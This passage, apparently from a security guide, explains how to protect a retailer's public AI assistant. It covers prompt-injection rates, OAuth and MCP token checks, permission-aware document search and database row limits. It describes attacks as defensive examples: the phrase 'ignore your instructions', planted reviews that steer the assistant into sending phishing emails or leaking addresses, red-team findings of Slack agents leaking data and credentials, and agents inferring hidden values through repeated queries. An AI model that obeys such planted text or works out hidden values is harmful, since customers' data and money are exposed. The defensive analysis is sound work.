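| 37.0% (Qwen 2.5 7B with a written list) | 37 | 370 | 3,700 |

These figures are rough because the attacks in the benchmark had already worked on other models. A casual visitor who types "ignore your instructions" will succeed less often than the table suggests, and a persistent attacker will succeed more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.1%, 15 attempts give 1.5%, somewhat above the 1.0% that Gray Swan measured. The formula overestimates because a scenario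 that resists one attack tends to resist the next, so the attempts are not really independent. Repeated attempts still help the attacker. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th.

Anthropic regards 200 attempts as generous to the attacker because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, but this is true only if someone is monitoring them. Strangers can practise on a public chat window. An attacker who finds a phrase that works can reuse it or share it, as Instagram's attackers did on Telegram, and the average rate is then of little use to the retailer.

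A model that resists every attack in a test may still fail against later ones. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 through a web browser succeeded. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of about 0.27%, or 27 in 10,000 attacks, would still produce zero successes in one such test out of twenty.

False alarms also grow with traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that a screen catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. With 1,000 attacks in the month, it stops 900 of them and interrupts about 10,000 honest customers, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. The retailer could make the screen less sensitive, but more attacks would get through.

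### What fixed rules miss

The model's own judgement is still useful, because some attacks break no rule that anyone could write in advance. Suppose a planted review tells the assistant to email the customer a link to a fake payment page. The email tool is permitted, and the message goes to the address on the customer's account, so a check on recipients lets it through even though its content is fraudulent. A model that recognises that a review is an odd place for an instruction can stop the attack, and so can a filter that reads the email before it is sent. Some newer designs instead track where each piece of data came from, but someone must still decide which sources may influence which actions.

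Judgement also helps with honest customers. A rule can cap a refund at the price paid, but it takes judgement to decide whether "the box was empty" and "I changed my mind" deserve the same treatment. Many small sites that run a chatbot plugin have nobody to write rules, so whatever resistance the developer trained into the model may be most of their protection.

An operator can't guarantee that a model or a screen will stop every attack. Better training and better screens reduce the number of successful attacks, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but the operator can measure the reduction only against attacks it has tried. A second layer multiplies the protection only if the two layers fail independently, which is doubtful when both are language models reading the same text.

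A check in ordinary code can guarantee only that a forbidden tool will not run, provided that the rule is right and the system has correctly identified the user. ServiceNow's chatbot failed to meet the second condition. The retailer should therefore use code for any limit that must not be broken, such as who can use the refund tool, how much it can pay out and whose orders the assistant can look up. It can then use the model and its screen to judge whether a particular complaint deserves a refund that the rules would allow.

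## Whose permissions should a tool call carry?

Code can restrict whose orders the assistant looks up only if each tool call includes an identity that the code can check. The simplest choice is a service account, which is the same for every visitor. The retailer can instead send the customer's identity, which is called on-behalf-of access. It can also send both the customer's identity and the agent's.

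Suppose a logged-in customer who owns order 48213 asks about order 48214, which belongs to a stranger. The model has no information about who owns the order before looking it up, so it outputs the same request whichever permissions the call carries. If the call uses a service account that can read every order, the order system returns the stranger's details. The order system can check ownership and refuse the request if the call carries the customer's identity instead.

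Adding the agent's identity changes nothing for that request, but it matters for actions that the customer may take and the assistant should not. For example, she can close her account on the retailer's website, so an assistant that carries only her identity can close it too. The account system can prevent this by allowing an action only when both the customer and the agent have permission for it.

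| Request through the chat | Service account | Customer's identity | Customer's and agent's identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own order | Returned | Returned | Returned |
| A stranger's order | Returned | Refused | Refused |
| Close her account | Depends on the service account's rights, which cover every customer | Allowed | Refused, unless the agent also has the right |
| Name in the order system's log | The program | The customer | Both |

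A retailer can make a service account safer by having the lookup tool add the logged-in customer's number to every query. That may be enough for a shop with one lookup tool. But the account can still read every order, so a second tool written without that condition would expose other customers' orders. On-behalf-of access puts the check in the order system, where it covers every tool. It also takes more work to build and maintain. Microsoft warns developers on its Foundry agent platform that each new tool adds another permission, token exchange, consent path and retry path.

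This scheme works less well for refunds, because a customer has no right to pay herself the retailer's money, and a tool with only her permissions could not issue one. The retailer can instead give her the right to request a refund on her own order, and have a separate program with the authority to pay apply the retailer's rules to the request. In *Designing Least-Privilege Tool Access for AI Agents with Microsoft Foundry*, a post from October 2026, Microsoft recommends narrow tools of this kind, such as tools that check an order's status or create a refund request, over general tools that run any database query or contact any web address.

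### Two Slack agents with too much authority

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes a month of authorised attacks on two agents that employees were using in the workplace chat service Slack. One agent, Saturday, helped with IT and security questions, and the other, DevBot, helped software developers. Both acted through over-privileged service accounts instead of using the permissions of the employee who asked.

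On-behalf-of access would have addressed that fault, but probably not all the others. In threads with several participants, an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. An agent can properly fetch data with one person's permissions and then repeat it to someone else in the same conversation, because those permissions don't control who sees the reply. A public assistant has the same problem if it keeps a shared memory or mixes up two customers' sessions.

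Access to GitHub also continued after a user had disconnected it. Prompt injection led an agent to disclose part of a service account's credentials, and the tester tricked an agent into posting a phishing message to a channel that reached all staff. The poster's abstract gives no success rates and covers only two workplace agents, so the study is weak evidence of how common these faults are. It does show that they occur in agents people were using for real work, which a test on a laboratory replica could not show.

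### From login to tool call

Most systems carry a user's identity with OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's data in another without learning the person's password. An authorization server checks who the person is and issues an access token, a piece of data that the program attaches to its requests. Many tokens contain readable fields and a digital signature that only the authorization server can produce, so the recipient can tell if anyone has altered a field.

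A token for the retailer's order system might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What the order system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The retailer's login server | It trusts this issuer |
| Subject | Customer 7731 | This customer owns the order |
| Audience | The order system | The token is meant for this system |
| Scope | Read orders | The scope covers the requested action |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | The time has not passed |

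The subject check is the easiest to forget. A scope such as "read orders" specifies a kind of action but not whose orders it covers. If the order system checks only the signature and the scope, customer 7731 can use a valid token to read another customer's order. Developers have to add a check that the customer in the token matches the order's owner in the database.

When the customer logs in, the retailer's website receives a token addressed to the assistant. The order system should refuse that token because it isn't the token's audience. The orchestrator therefore asks the authorization server to swap it for a second token, a step called token exchange. The second token is addressed to the order system and identifies the same customer, but may have a narrower scope. It can also identify the agent, so the order system can apply the agent's limits as well as the customer's.

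An access token usually works for anyone who holds it. A short expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, and restricting its audience limits which services will accept it.

Some tasks need more permission than the first token gives. If the customer asks to change a delivery address, the order system can reject the request and return the name of the missing scope. The website then asks her to log in again or enter a code, and the authorization server issues a token with the wider scope. This step-up authorization lets the retailer start every conversation with read access only. The wider permission normally lasts until the new token expires, so a token for changing addresses should last only a few minutes or cover a single call.

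### Identity comes from the login, never from the chat

The lookup tool should accept only an order number. The orchestrator then attaches the token from the visitor's login session, which the model never receives and cannot change. If the tool also took a customer number, the model would fill in both numbers from the conversation, and a visitor could type any customer's number.

The same goes for statements in the conversation that someone has already passed a check. Kaya and colleagues found chatbot plugins that accepted a conversation history forged in the browser, so even an earlier "reply" from the assistant confirming a visitor's identity is not proof of it. ServiceNow's chatbot accepted an email address as proof of identity, and Meta's recovery system failed to check an email address against its records.

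A token provides security only if the program that receives it checks it properly. Anthropic tells developers who connect services to Claude to verify the signature, issuer, audience, expiry and subject of a signed identity statement on every request. They must keep a list of trusted issuers for each customer organisation and reject any other issuer, even if the signature is valid. Anthropic also advises them to use an existing library for this instead of writing their own.

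Anonymous visitors have no token, so the assistant should offer them only tools that are safe for anyone to use, such as a search of the public help pages. Microsoft's October post allows unauthenticated tools only after the operator confirms that it intends anonymous access. Guest buyers who want to track a parcel are a harder case. The retailer could email a one-time link to the address already on the order, and show the order only to whoever opens the link.

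Visitors don't have to log in before they start chatting. Anthropic describes "lazy authentication", in which a server answers calls to its public tools and requires a login only when the agent calls a protected one. Claude then shows the user a button to connect and continues once the user has logged in. On the retailer's site, a visitor could ask about the returns policy anonymously and log in only when she asked about her parcel.

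### A list of tools is not a permission

Hiding a tool from the model, as Uppala's proxy did, stops the model from using it but doesn't stop anyone else. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) describes a demonstration system in which three agents, for sales, finance and inventory, shared one MCP server with eight tools. The sales agent could use four of the tools, and the other two agents could use two each. Copilot Studio enforced these limits, so the finance agent could not call the inventory tool even if the model tried to.

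Gomez then looked for server code that enforced the same limits and found none. The server required no password, token or identity, so anyone with its web address could have used all eight tools while the demonstration was online. Gomez blames his own design, not Microsoft's product. He suggests asking "who enforces this when the caller is not the agent?" about any limit on tools.

One remedy he recommends is Data API builder, free and open-source software from Microsoft that connects agents to databases and includes an MCP server. It can restrict each role to certain tables and fields, and it applies those rules to every tool. But its standard tools are general, such as "read records". If an operator switches to them and writes no rules, a tool list that had separate entries for credit checks and stock levels will have just one, for reading everything the operator has exposed. A developer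 can avoid this by registering a stored procedure (a query saved in the database) as its own named tool.

### MCP authorization since July 2026

Gomez's server did not break the MCP standard, because authorization in MCP is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, sets out what remote servers and their clients should do if they support authorization. The rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. The MCP server accepts and checks tokens issued by an authorization server, which may belong to someone else.

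The full procedure is easiest to follow when the two sides have had no earlier contact. Suppose the retailer opens its order server to customers' own AI assistants.

1. The customer's assistant sends a request without a token. The order server refuses it and returns the address of a document called protected resource metadata.
2. This document names the authorization servers the retailer trusts. The assistant picks one and fetches a description of how to use it.
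3. The assistant identifies itself, normally with a web address that leads to a file containing its name and the addresses to which the browser may return.
4. The assistant opens the customer's browser. She logs in with the retailer and approves the requested scopes, and the authorization server sends the browser back with a temporary code.
5. The assistant checks which issuer the code came from and exchanges it for an access token. It must also present a secret value that it created earlier for this login, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
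6. The assistant repeats its first request with the token attached. The order server checks the token and returns the order.

In steps 4 and 5, the assistant must name the server it wants to reach, and every MCP server must reject tokens meant for another. Otherwise, a malicious server could use a token it received to access another server that trusts the same issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that restricting a token to its intended server works only when the authorization server supports it.

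The issuer check in step 5 prevents a mix-up attack. An assistant may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to trick the assistant into sending it a code that an honest server issued. The assistant must record the expected issuer's name before it opens the browser, then compare it character by character with the name that comes back with the code. If a server has announced that it includes its name but leaves it out, the assistant must reject the response. If the server made no such announcement and sends no name, the assistant may proceed, so the check doesn't cover older servers that omit their names. The project expects to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

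Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets a related rule for the credentials that identify the assistant itself. The assistant must store them under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never use them with another. If an MCP server switches to a new authorization server, the assistant must register again. Otherwise, a server could switch to an attacker's authorization server and collect the assistant's old credentials.

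Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of these ideas are new to OAuth. The revision mostly applies established practice to clients that deal with many servers and many issuers. The retailer's own assistant, with one login server and five tools, is in little danger of a mix-up attack, but it needs the audience, expiry and ownership checks as much as any other agent.

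Another change in July helps assistants that serve many people at once. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision removed sessions from the protocol. The authorization rules also require a token in every request to a protected remote server, so the server can authorize each call using the token sent with it, without relying on a protocol session. Servers that run on the same machine as the agent instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings that the operator supplies when the program starts. On a public assistant, this can easily lead to all users sharing one service account.

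MCP servers often have to call another system, and the customer's identity can get lost in that second call. The order server might need to look up a parcel's location in a warehouse database. It must not forward the token it received, because that token was meant only for the order server. The specification requires a separate token from the warehouse's own authorization server but does not define how that token should carry the customer's identity. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (May 2026) described companies as improvising a solution to this problem and cited an open request to add on-behalf-of token exchange to the standard. If the order server instead uses a service account that can read the whole warehouse database, the customer's token protects only the call to the order server, which then has to check that the parcel belongs to the customer before looking it up.

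### When a company decides for its users

Step 4 above, in which the user approves access, works for a shopper with her own account but poorly for an employer, because every employee would have to approve every server and the security team would have no say in what they connected. An alternative in the Model Context Protocol, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, was declared stable in June 2026. It gives the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to log in to other applications.

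An employee logs in to the AI assistant through the identity provider. When the assistant needs access to an MCP server, it requests a grant from the provider, which checks the company's policy. The policy might, for example, limit access to the finance group. If the policy allows access, the provider returns a signed grant that identifies the employee, the assistant and the authorization server that may accept it. The assistant exchanges the grant at that authorization server for an ordinary access token, and the employee never sees an approval screen.

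Under *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the draft standard behind this procedure, the tool's authorization server can still reject the identity provider's grant or issue a token with fewer permissions. A company can therefore enable a server for its staff while the supplier keeps control of its own access rules.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude and Microsoft added it to its Visual Studio Code editor. Seven suppliers of MCP servers, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear, had adopted it by the announcement. Anthropic's version is still in beta, for organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. The procedure works only if the identity provider, the assistant and the tool's authorization server all support it, and the Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to collect cases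 where they fail to work together. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, also organised a test among suppliers of which MCP authorization features work at the scale of a large company.

The documentation for Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension promises that when a company revokes an employee's access at the identity provider, the change takes effect immediately in all assistants. This seems too strong, because the provider can refuse new grants immediately but an existing access token may keep working until it expires. *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, from SlashID, a company that sells identity monitoring, notes that in the draft standard's example a 300-second grant produces an access token that lasts 24 hours. Such a token could keep working for nearly a day after the company revokes access. The tool's supplier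 chooses the token's lifetime and can make it much shorter. Anthropic's instructions note that with a lifetime of an hour, for example, users do not have to log in again each time a token expires, because Claude fetches new tokens in the background.

For a public assistant, this is mostly useful for internal work. The retailer could use it for the staff who review large refunds with an agent's help. Its shoppers don't have an employer's identity provider, and the extension's documentation describes individual approval as ideal for consumer applications. Parecki and colleagues do mention that the same pattern could arise with customer accounts, for instance when several services already trust one customer login.

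### Products that give agents an identity

A system can apply separate limits to an agent only if the agent has its own account. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to give each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner, a stated purpose and only the roles its tasks require. A company can then switch off one agent, or trace what it did, without affecting the others.

Microsoft's product for this is Entra Agent ID, part of the Entra service that many companies use for employee logins. Each agent identity belongs to a template called a blueprint. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent acts for a logged-in user. The user's application sends the user's token to the blueprint. The blueprint proves its identity to Entra and receives a second token, which names the particular agent. The agent then presents both tokens to Entra, which checks that the user's token was meant for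 this blueprint and that the agent belongs to it. If both checks pass, Entra issues a token for the tool. This is the combined arrangement from the retailer example, with Entra as the authorization server.

The firm Compass Security (2026) tested how well the product limits the permissions an administrator can give an agent. Microsoft blocks some of the most powerful ones, but the tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services and succeeded with 944. The firm classed six of these as powerful enough to be dangerous, and some of the six had much the same effect as permissions that Microsoft had blocked. An operator therefore can't rely on the product to block excessive permissions.

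The tester also found that login credentials are stored only on the blueprint, so anyone who steals them may be able to act as every agent made from it. Agents can also inherit permissions from the blueprint, and these do not appear in an agent's own record. A retailer with both a public assistant and internal agents would be wise to give the public one a separate blueprint, and to check both that blueprint and the assistant's own record when it reviews what the assistant can do.

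Okta focuses on connections between applications. Its Cross App Access is the commercial name for the pattern that Parecki and colleagues are standardising. An administrator names a requesting application, such as an agent, and an application that holds data. According to Okta, the connection runs in one direction only, so letting an agent read from a calendar gives the calendar no access to the agent. Okta (2026) added Cross App Access to its standard login product in August, under the name Agent SSO. A separate product, Okta for AI Agents, keeps a register of a company's agents and manages their access.

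Most of these mechanisms are designed for agents used by employees. Microsoft's *Least privilege AI agents* (2026) covers a case closer to the retailer's. It introduces a template, made with the identity company Curity, for a customer support application in which customers ask an agent for reports on their own share trades. The agent must never show one customer another's data.

### What a valid token does not stop

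The planted product review can still get the assistant to email a customer's address to an attacker when every identity check is in place. The lookup tool fetches the address with the customer's own token. The issuer, audience, scope and expiry are all correct, and the order really is hers. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, writes of OAuth, "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

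User-scoped access still reduces the damage. If the review hijacks 200 conversations, the attacker can reach the records of at most 200 customers. With a service account that can read every order, one hijacked conversation could be enough to reach every customer's records.

The identity provider is unlikely to detect the theft. SlashID observes that identity providers can track when a token is issued but not what the agent then does with it. An agent might receive a token to read chat messages at 14:02 and use it to copy every channel by 14:03. The token also doesn't record why the agent made a call, so a request from the customer looks the same as one from a poisoned review.

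Step-up authorization helps only if the person approving the request understands it. An injected instruction can trigger a request for wider access, and a customer mid-conversation may approve it out of habit. The website should therefore describe the exact action, such as "send your order details to this address", instead of asking the customer whether to continue.

A dishonest customer doesn't need prompt injection to seek an undeserved refund, because her token is genuine and she is entitled to request a refund on her own order. The retailer has to examine each refund call to limit the amount, the number of requests and the evidence it accepts.

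## How is the data a model can retrieve restricted?

A call to the order tool involves one record with one owner, so the order system can compare that owner with the customer identified in the token. A document search is harder to restrict because one question can match text from anywhere in the index, and many documents have no single owner.

### A store with nothing private in it

The strongest measure is to connect the public assistant only to a separate store of material that is fit for publication. The retailer copies its help pages, product manuals and returns policy into this store and nothing else. A prompt injection can't extract staff notes from the store because it doesn't contain any, and this protection doesn't depend on a filter. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) proposes an elaborate access-control design for document search and lists public data among the cases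 that don't need it.

The assistant's own credentials should give it no access to the internal store. Otherwise, the separation depends on nobody changing a setting. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* advises companies that want stricter isolation between departments to give each one its own document collection and access policy. The same arrangement works for separating public users from staff.

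However, the assistant becomes less useful because it can't look up things an experienced support worker would, such as staff notes about a kettle with a known fault, unpublished repair steps or how a colleague settled a similar complaint last month. The retailer can make some of this information available by having staff rewrite useful notes as public help pages, but someone then has to keep those pages up to date. The assistant can still get personal data, such as an order's status, from the order tool.

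Customer reviews should stay out of this store, even though they are public, because they could contain planted instructions. The retailer also has to restrict who can write to the store, which Deloitte's product did not do.

An ordinary shop probably needs only a public data store and an order tool. The other controls are for companies whose customers need to search documents that other customers must not see.

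### Permission-aware retrieval, step by step

Suppose the retailer also supplies 100 business customers, each with its own contract and price list, and keeps all these documents in one index. Software cuts each document into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The search turns the question into a vector too and returns the nearest chunks. If a hotel's buyer asks what discount the hotel gets on chairs, a chunk from a rival hotel's contract may be as near to the question as one from the hotel's own contract.

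Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested this with 300 synthetic documents belonging to three departments. They ran 300 searches in which a user from one department asked for another department's documents. Without an access check, 98–100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with a check none did. The 98–100% figure is high because the searches were designed to find forbidden documents, so it does not estimate how often leaks happen by accident. The researchers also tried 90 prompt injections, which retrieved forbidden text in 62–80% of cases without the check and in none with it. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

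In their notation, a secure search for a question *q* by a user *u* returns the documents *d* for which relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit. Here θ is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access rule. Ordinary search tests only the first condition. Permission-aware RAG tests both:

1. An indexing program reads each document together with its access control list (ACL), which names the users and groups allowed to read it.
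2. The program copies this list onto every chunk of the document.
3. When a customer asks a question, the application takes her identity from the login and passes it to the search service.
4. The service works out which groups she belongs to, such as "buyers at Northgate Hotels".
5. It restricts the search to chunks whose list includes her or one of her groups.
6. The orchestrator puts the resulting chunks into the model's input.

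Azure AI Search can do most of this itself. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* explains that the service reads the user's identity from a token, looks up their groups and adds the filter to the query. If the lookup fails, the whole query fails. If the application sends no user token, the search returns only documents open to everyone, which suits an anonymous visitor. But two preview versions from 2025 returned every document in that case if the application itself had valid credentials. Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

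The feature is still a preview and fits employees better than customers. For documents from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, it does not support access by external or guest users. The retailer would probably use the older method, which Microsoft recommends for custom identity systems. The retailer's own application supplies the customer's identity as a string, and the search service looks for that string in each chunk's list. This check is only as reliable as the code that supplies the string.

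Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, has the same weakness. It identifies users by email address without checking that the person asking owns the address. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* warns that the feature is "not a security boundary" unless the application authenticates users first, which ServiceNow's chatbot did not do.

Glean, a commercial search product for company documents, also carries over permissions from the applications it indexes. Companies with complicated sharing rules can keep them in a separate authorization system, such as the open-source OpenFGA or SpiceDB. These systems store relationships, such as a person's membership in a group and the group's access to a folder, and use them to determine whether the person can read a given file. The application can fetch a list of permitted documents before the search or check each result afterwards.

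### Why filtering afterwards can return too little

Checking results after the search is easy to build, but it can leave the model with nothing to read. In pgvector, a free extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, approximate indexes save time by collecting a fixed number of nearby chunks before applying the filter. The common HNSW index collects 40 by default. pgEdge's *Filtering*, a hosted copy of pgvector's documentation, gives an example in which a filter that matches 10% of the rows leaves about four results.

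Each of the retailer's business customers can see about 1% of the index. If a share *s* of the chunks is permitted and these are scattered at random among the nearest ones, filtering *n* candidates leaves an average of *n* × *s*. The chance that none is left is (1 − *s*)^*n*.

| Share the customer may see | Expected results from 40 candidates | Chance of none | Expected results from 200 candidates | Chance of none |
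|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.5% | 20 | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 67% | 2 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 96% | 0.2 | 82% |

So with the default setting, the search would return nothing for two out of three questions from a business customer, although her contract is in the index. Real results could be better, because a question that mentions Northgate Hotels should be nearer to that hotel's documents. They could be worse if the contracts share most of their wording. In a test by Arceo and Narsing, the search fetched five times as many chunks as it needed and then filtered them. It found all the correct results in an index of 100 chunks but only 0.2% in an index of 50,000.

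One remedy is to filter before searching. If the database has an ordinary index on the customer number, it can find her few hundred chunks and compare the question with each one. pgvector can also keep scanning until it has enough permitted results or reaches a limit, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains. Other engines filter during the search. OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* describes a method that returns the full number of results whenever enough permitted ones exist.

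Returning too few results makes the assistant less useful but does not leak anything. Security depends more on which program removes the forbidden chunks. pgvector filters after the search but inside the database, so the application never receives the forbidden chunks. If the application does the filtering instead, a bug in it can pass someone else's contract to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore calls filtering after retrieval insufficient on its own and uses it only as a second check.

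There is little evidence on how often such bugs cause leaks. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated faults in an application's filter and found leaks in 2 of 1,000 queries. They found none when the database did the filtering. The leak rate depends on the faults they chose to simulate, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems leak. A survey, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones, but it relies partly on this simulation and on Arceo and Narsing's experiment. The conclusion is still reasonable, because an early check leaves fewer programs that could make the mistake.

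### When the access list is out of date

The copied list can also be out of date. Suppose the retailer's index copies permissions every night at 2 a.m. At 9 a.m. on Monday, a buyer leaves Northgate Hotels for a competitor, and the retailer removes her from the hotel's group. Later that morning, she logs in and asks the assistant for the hotel's chair prices. The index still lists her in the group, so the filter lets the contract through. She can keep reading it until 2 a.m. on Tuesday, 17 hours after the retailer removed her.

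The gap can last much longer. Azure's SharePoint indexer now detects a permission change on a single file at its next run, but it misses a change to a folder whose files inherit its permissions. The index then uses the old permissions until someone requests a refresh. Mindbreeze's search product had a similar fault. A SharePoint connector that had been inactive for more than 60 days could miss permission changes when it restarted, according to the company's *SharePoint Online Connector loses changes if ChangeToken older than 60 days* (2025). Mindbreeze rated the fault as high severity and fixed it.

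Some operators knowingly accept a delay before permission changes take effect in retrieval. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project with highly sensitive documents in which the customer agreed to a limited delay, so a user whose access had been revoked might still see content until the next scheduled update. The engineers suggest shortening the delay by having SharePoint trigger an update whenever permissions change.

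A live check closes most of the gap. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) describes an assistant that filters results with the copied list, then checks with Google Drive that the user still has access. Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base does the same for Google Drive, SharePoint, OneDrive and Confluence, and withholds a document if the check fails or takes too long. It can't run this check for files in Amazon's S3 storage or for custom sources, where the operator supplies the list. The retailer's contracts would probably be in this group, so its own software would have to update the index whenever the retailer removes a buyer. A live check can also only remove results, so a buyer who gained access this morning still has to wait for the next copy.

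In September 2026, Amazon added a way to check whether a given user can see a given document in the index, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support* (2026). When a customer complains that a document is missing, the check helps an operator tell whether permissions are the cause. An operator can also use it to confirm that a former buyer has lost access.

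### Rows, columns and model-written queries

Orders and payments are stored in database tables, where each row can include its owner's customer number. The safest tool for retrieving them runs a fixed parameterised query. A developer writes the database command in advance, with gaps for the order number, which comes from the model, and the customer number, which comes from the login. The database treats both as plain values.

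A fixed query answers only the questions its developer expected. To answer a customer who asks how much she spent on garden tools last year, the model needs either another tool or permission to write its own queries in SQL, the usual database language. Model-written SQL is much more flexible, but the developer can't review it in advance, and a query that doesn't filter by customer number would return every customer's orders.

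Row-level security moves that condition into the database. An administrator attaches a rule to the orders table so that every query returns only rows whose customer number matches the current user's. Even if the model writes a query for all orders, the database returns only that customer's. This is stronger than the single query Budigi and Sirigiri recommend, in which the application still has to include the condition each time.

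PostgreSQL's row rules can fail in at least three ways. The owner of a table normally bypasses its row rules, so the assistant must not connect as the owner. Many applications use a session setting to tell the database who the customer is, and a model that can write any SQL may be able to change that setting and read another customer's data. If the application reuses a connection without resetting it, the database may also treat the next customer as the previous one. Credentials limited to one customer avoid all three problems.

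The retailer can also limit which columns the assistant reads by using a view, a saved query that works like a table. The assistant could have read-only access to a view that includes order dates and delivery status but not fraud scores. A PostgreSQL view normally reads the underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner, so a view created by an administrator may show every customer's rows unless the developer switches on the option that applies the caller's permissions instead. Masking hides part of a value, such as all but the last four digits of a card number.

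*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,621 trials of such limits, using four models and imitation versions of two business systems. The researchers' software, based on a product of their employer, Redpanda, removed rows and fields before the model received them and blocked forbidden changes. A trial failed if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, 57.6% of trials failed when only the prompt stated the rules, and 0.2% failed with the software. The agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests with the software and 79.1% without it, though some of the lost completions had broken the rules. The rate of safe and useful completions rose by about 22 percentage points with the software.

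Removing a value does not always keep it secret. In four trials, the agent never received a protected value but worked it out exactly from other information and included it in its answer. In another, it learned something from the number of rows a filtered query returned. Suppose the retailer hides a customer's credit limit but lets the model filter by it. The model can query for customers with a limit above $5,000, check whether the row appears, then halve the range and repeat. Fourteen such queries identify any whole-dollar limit up to $10,000. A hidden column must therefore be unavailable for filtering and sorting as well as for display.

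### An insurance example from AWS

AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* shows how these pieces work together for an insurer that keeps its claims in a lakehouse, which stores data as files but lets users query it like a database. Policyholders may see only their own claims, adjusters see the claims they manage, and administrators see everything. The insurer's agent has five tools, one of which runs SQL that the model writes.

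1. A user logs in, and the login service issues a token that includes her group.
2. When the agent calls a tool, the call goes through a gateway, which checks the token.
3. A small program at the gateway, called an interceptor, looks up the database role for her group and obtains short-lived credentials for that role.
4. The interceptor adds these credentials to the call and sends it to the MCP server behind the gateway.
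5. The server queries the lakehouse with them, and AWS's data-permission service, Lake Formation, leaves out the rows and columns that the role may not read.

The model can write queries of any breadth, because the limit applies to the credentials. With the swap, the server also never needs standing access to every insurer's or customer's data.

In the example's published code, the credentials depend on the user's group, so an operator should check how finely the groups divide people before copying it. If all policyholders share one role, a row filter tied to that role gives them all access to the same rows, and another control has to enforce "only their own claims".

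The design in AWS's *Propagate user authorization context* post avoids this problem. It copies an attribute from the signed login token into credentials that last 15 minutes, and the database blocks reads of any section that doesn't match the attribute. The agent has no other access to the table. AWS uses the method to separate a sales department from a finance department, but the attribute could also be a customer number. Documents get weaker protection in the same design. The search service can't tie the filter to the credentials, so the agent's code has to add it to each search, and a bug in that code could expose both departments' documents.

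### Permissions that were already too broad

All these methods enforce the permissions they are given, so data is overshared when those permissions are too broad. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for employees. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that Copilot shows staff only what they already have permission to see, but that the problem is how much they have permission to see. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a site with sensitive personnel documents that someone had shared with the whole company. Nobody may have noticed while people had to browse to the site, but Copilot shows its contents as soon as somebody asks a matching question.

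| Source of the figures | Finding |
|---|---|
| ShareGate, survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders | 29% said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data they should not have accessed; 93% were confident in their controls |
| Syskit, study of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 | 43% had completed a permission review |
| CoreView, survey of security leaders | Two-thirds had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears of exposure |
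| Cyera, assessments of hundreds of Microsoft 365 environments | More than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee in a typical case |
| Concentric AI, second half of 2025 | Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation |

*UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence* (Salivio, 2026) reported the first set of figures, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) the second, and *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) the third. The last two come from the companies' own publications, Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* and Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025*.

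All five companies sell tools for managing or securing this kind of data, and their customers may have worse problems than most. The ShareGate figure comes closest to counting actual incidents, but it depends on what managers remember and are willing to admit. Concentric AI's figure is hard to interpret because the same report gives an average of just over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation, which would mean nearly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction. "Accessed" can hardly mean that a person read them. The surveys are better evidence that broad permissions are common than that they often cause harm.

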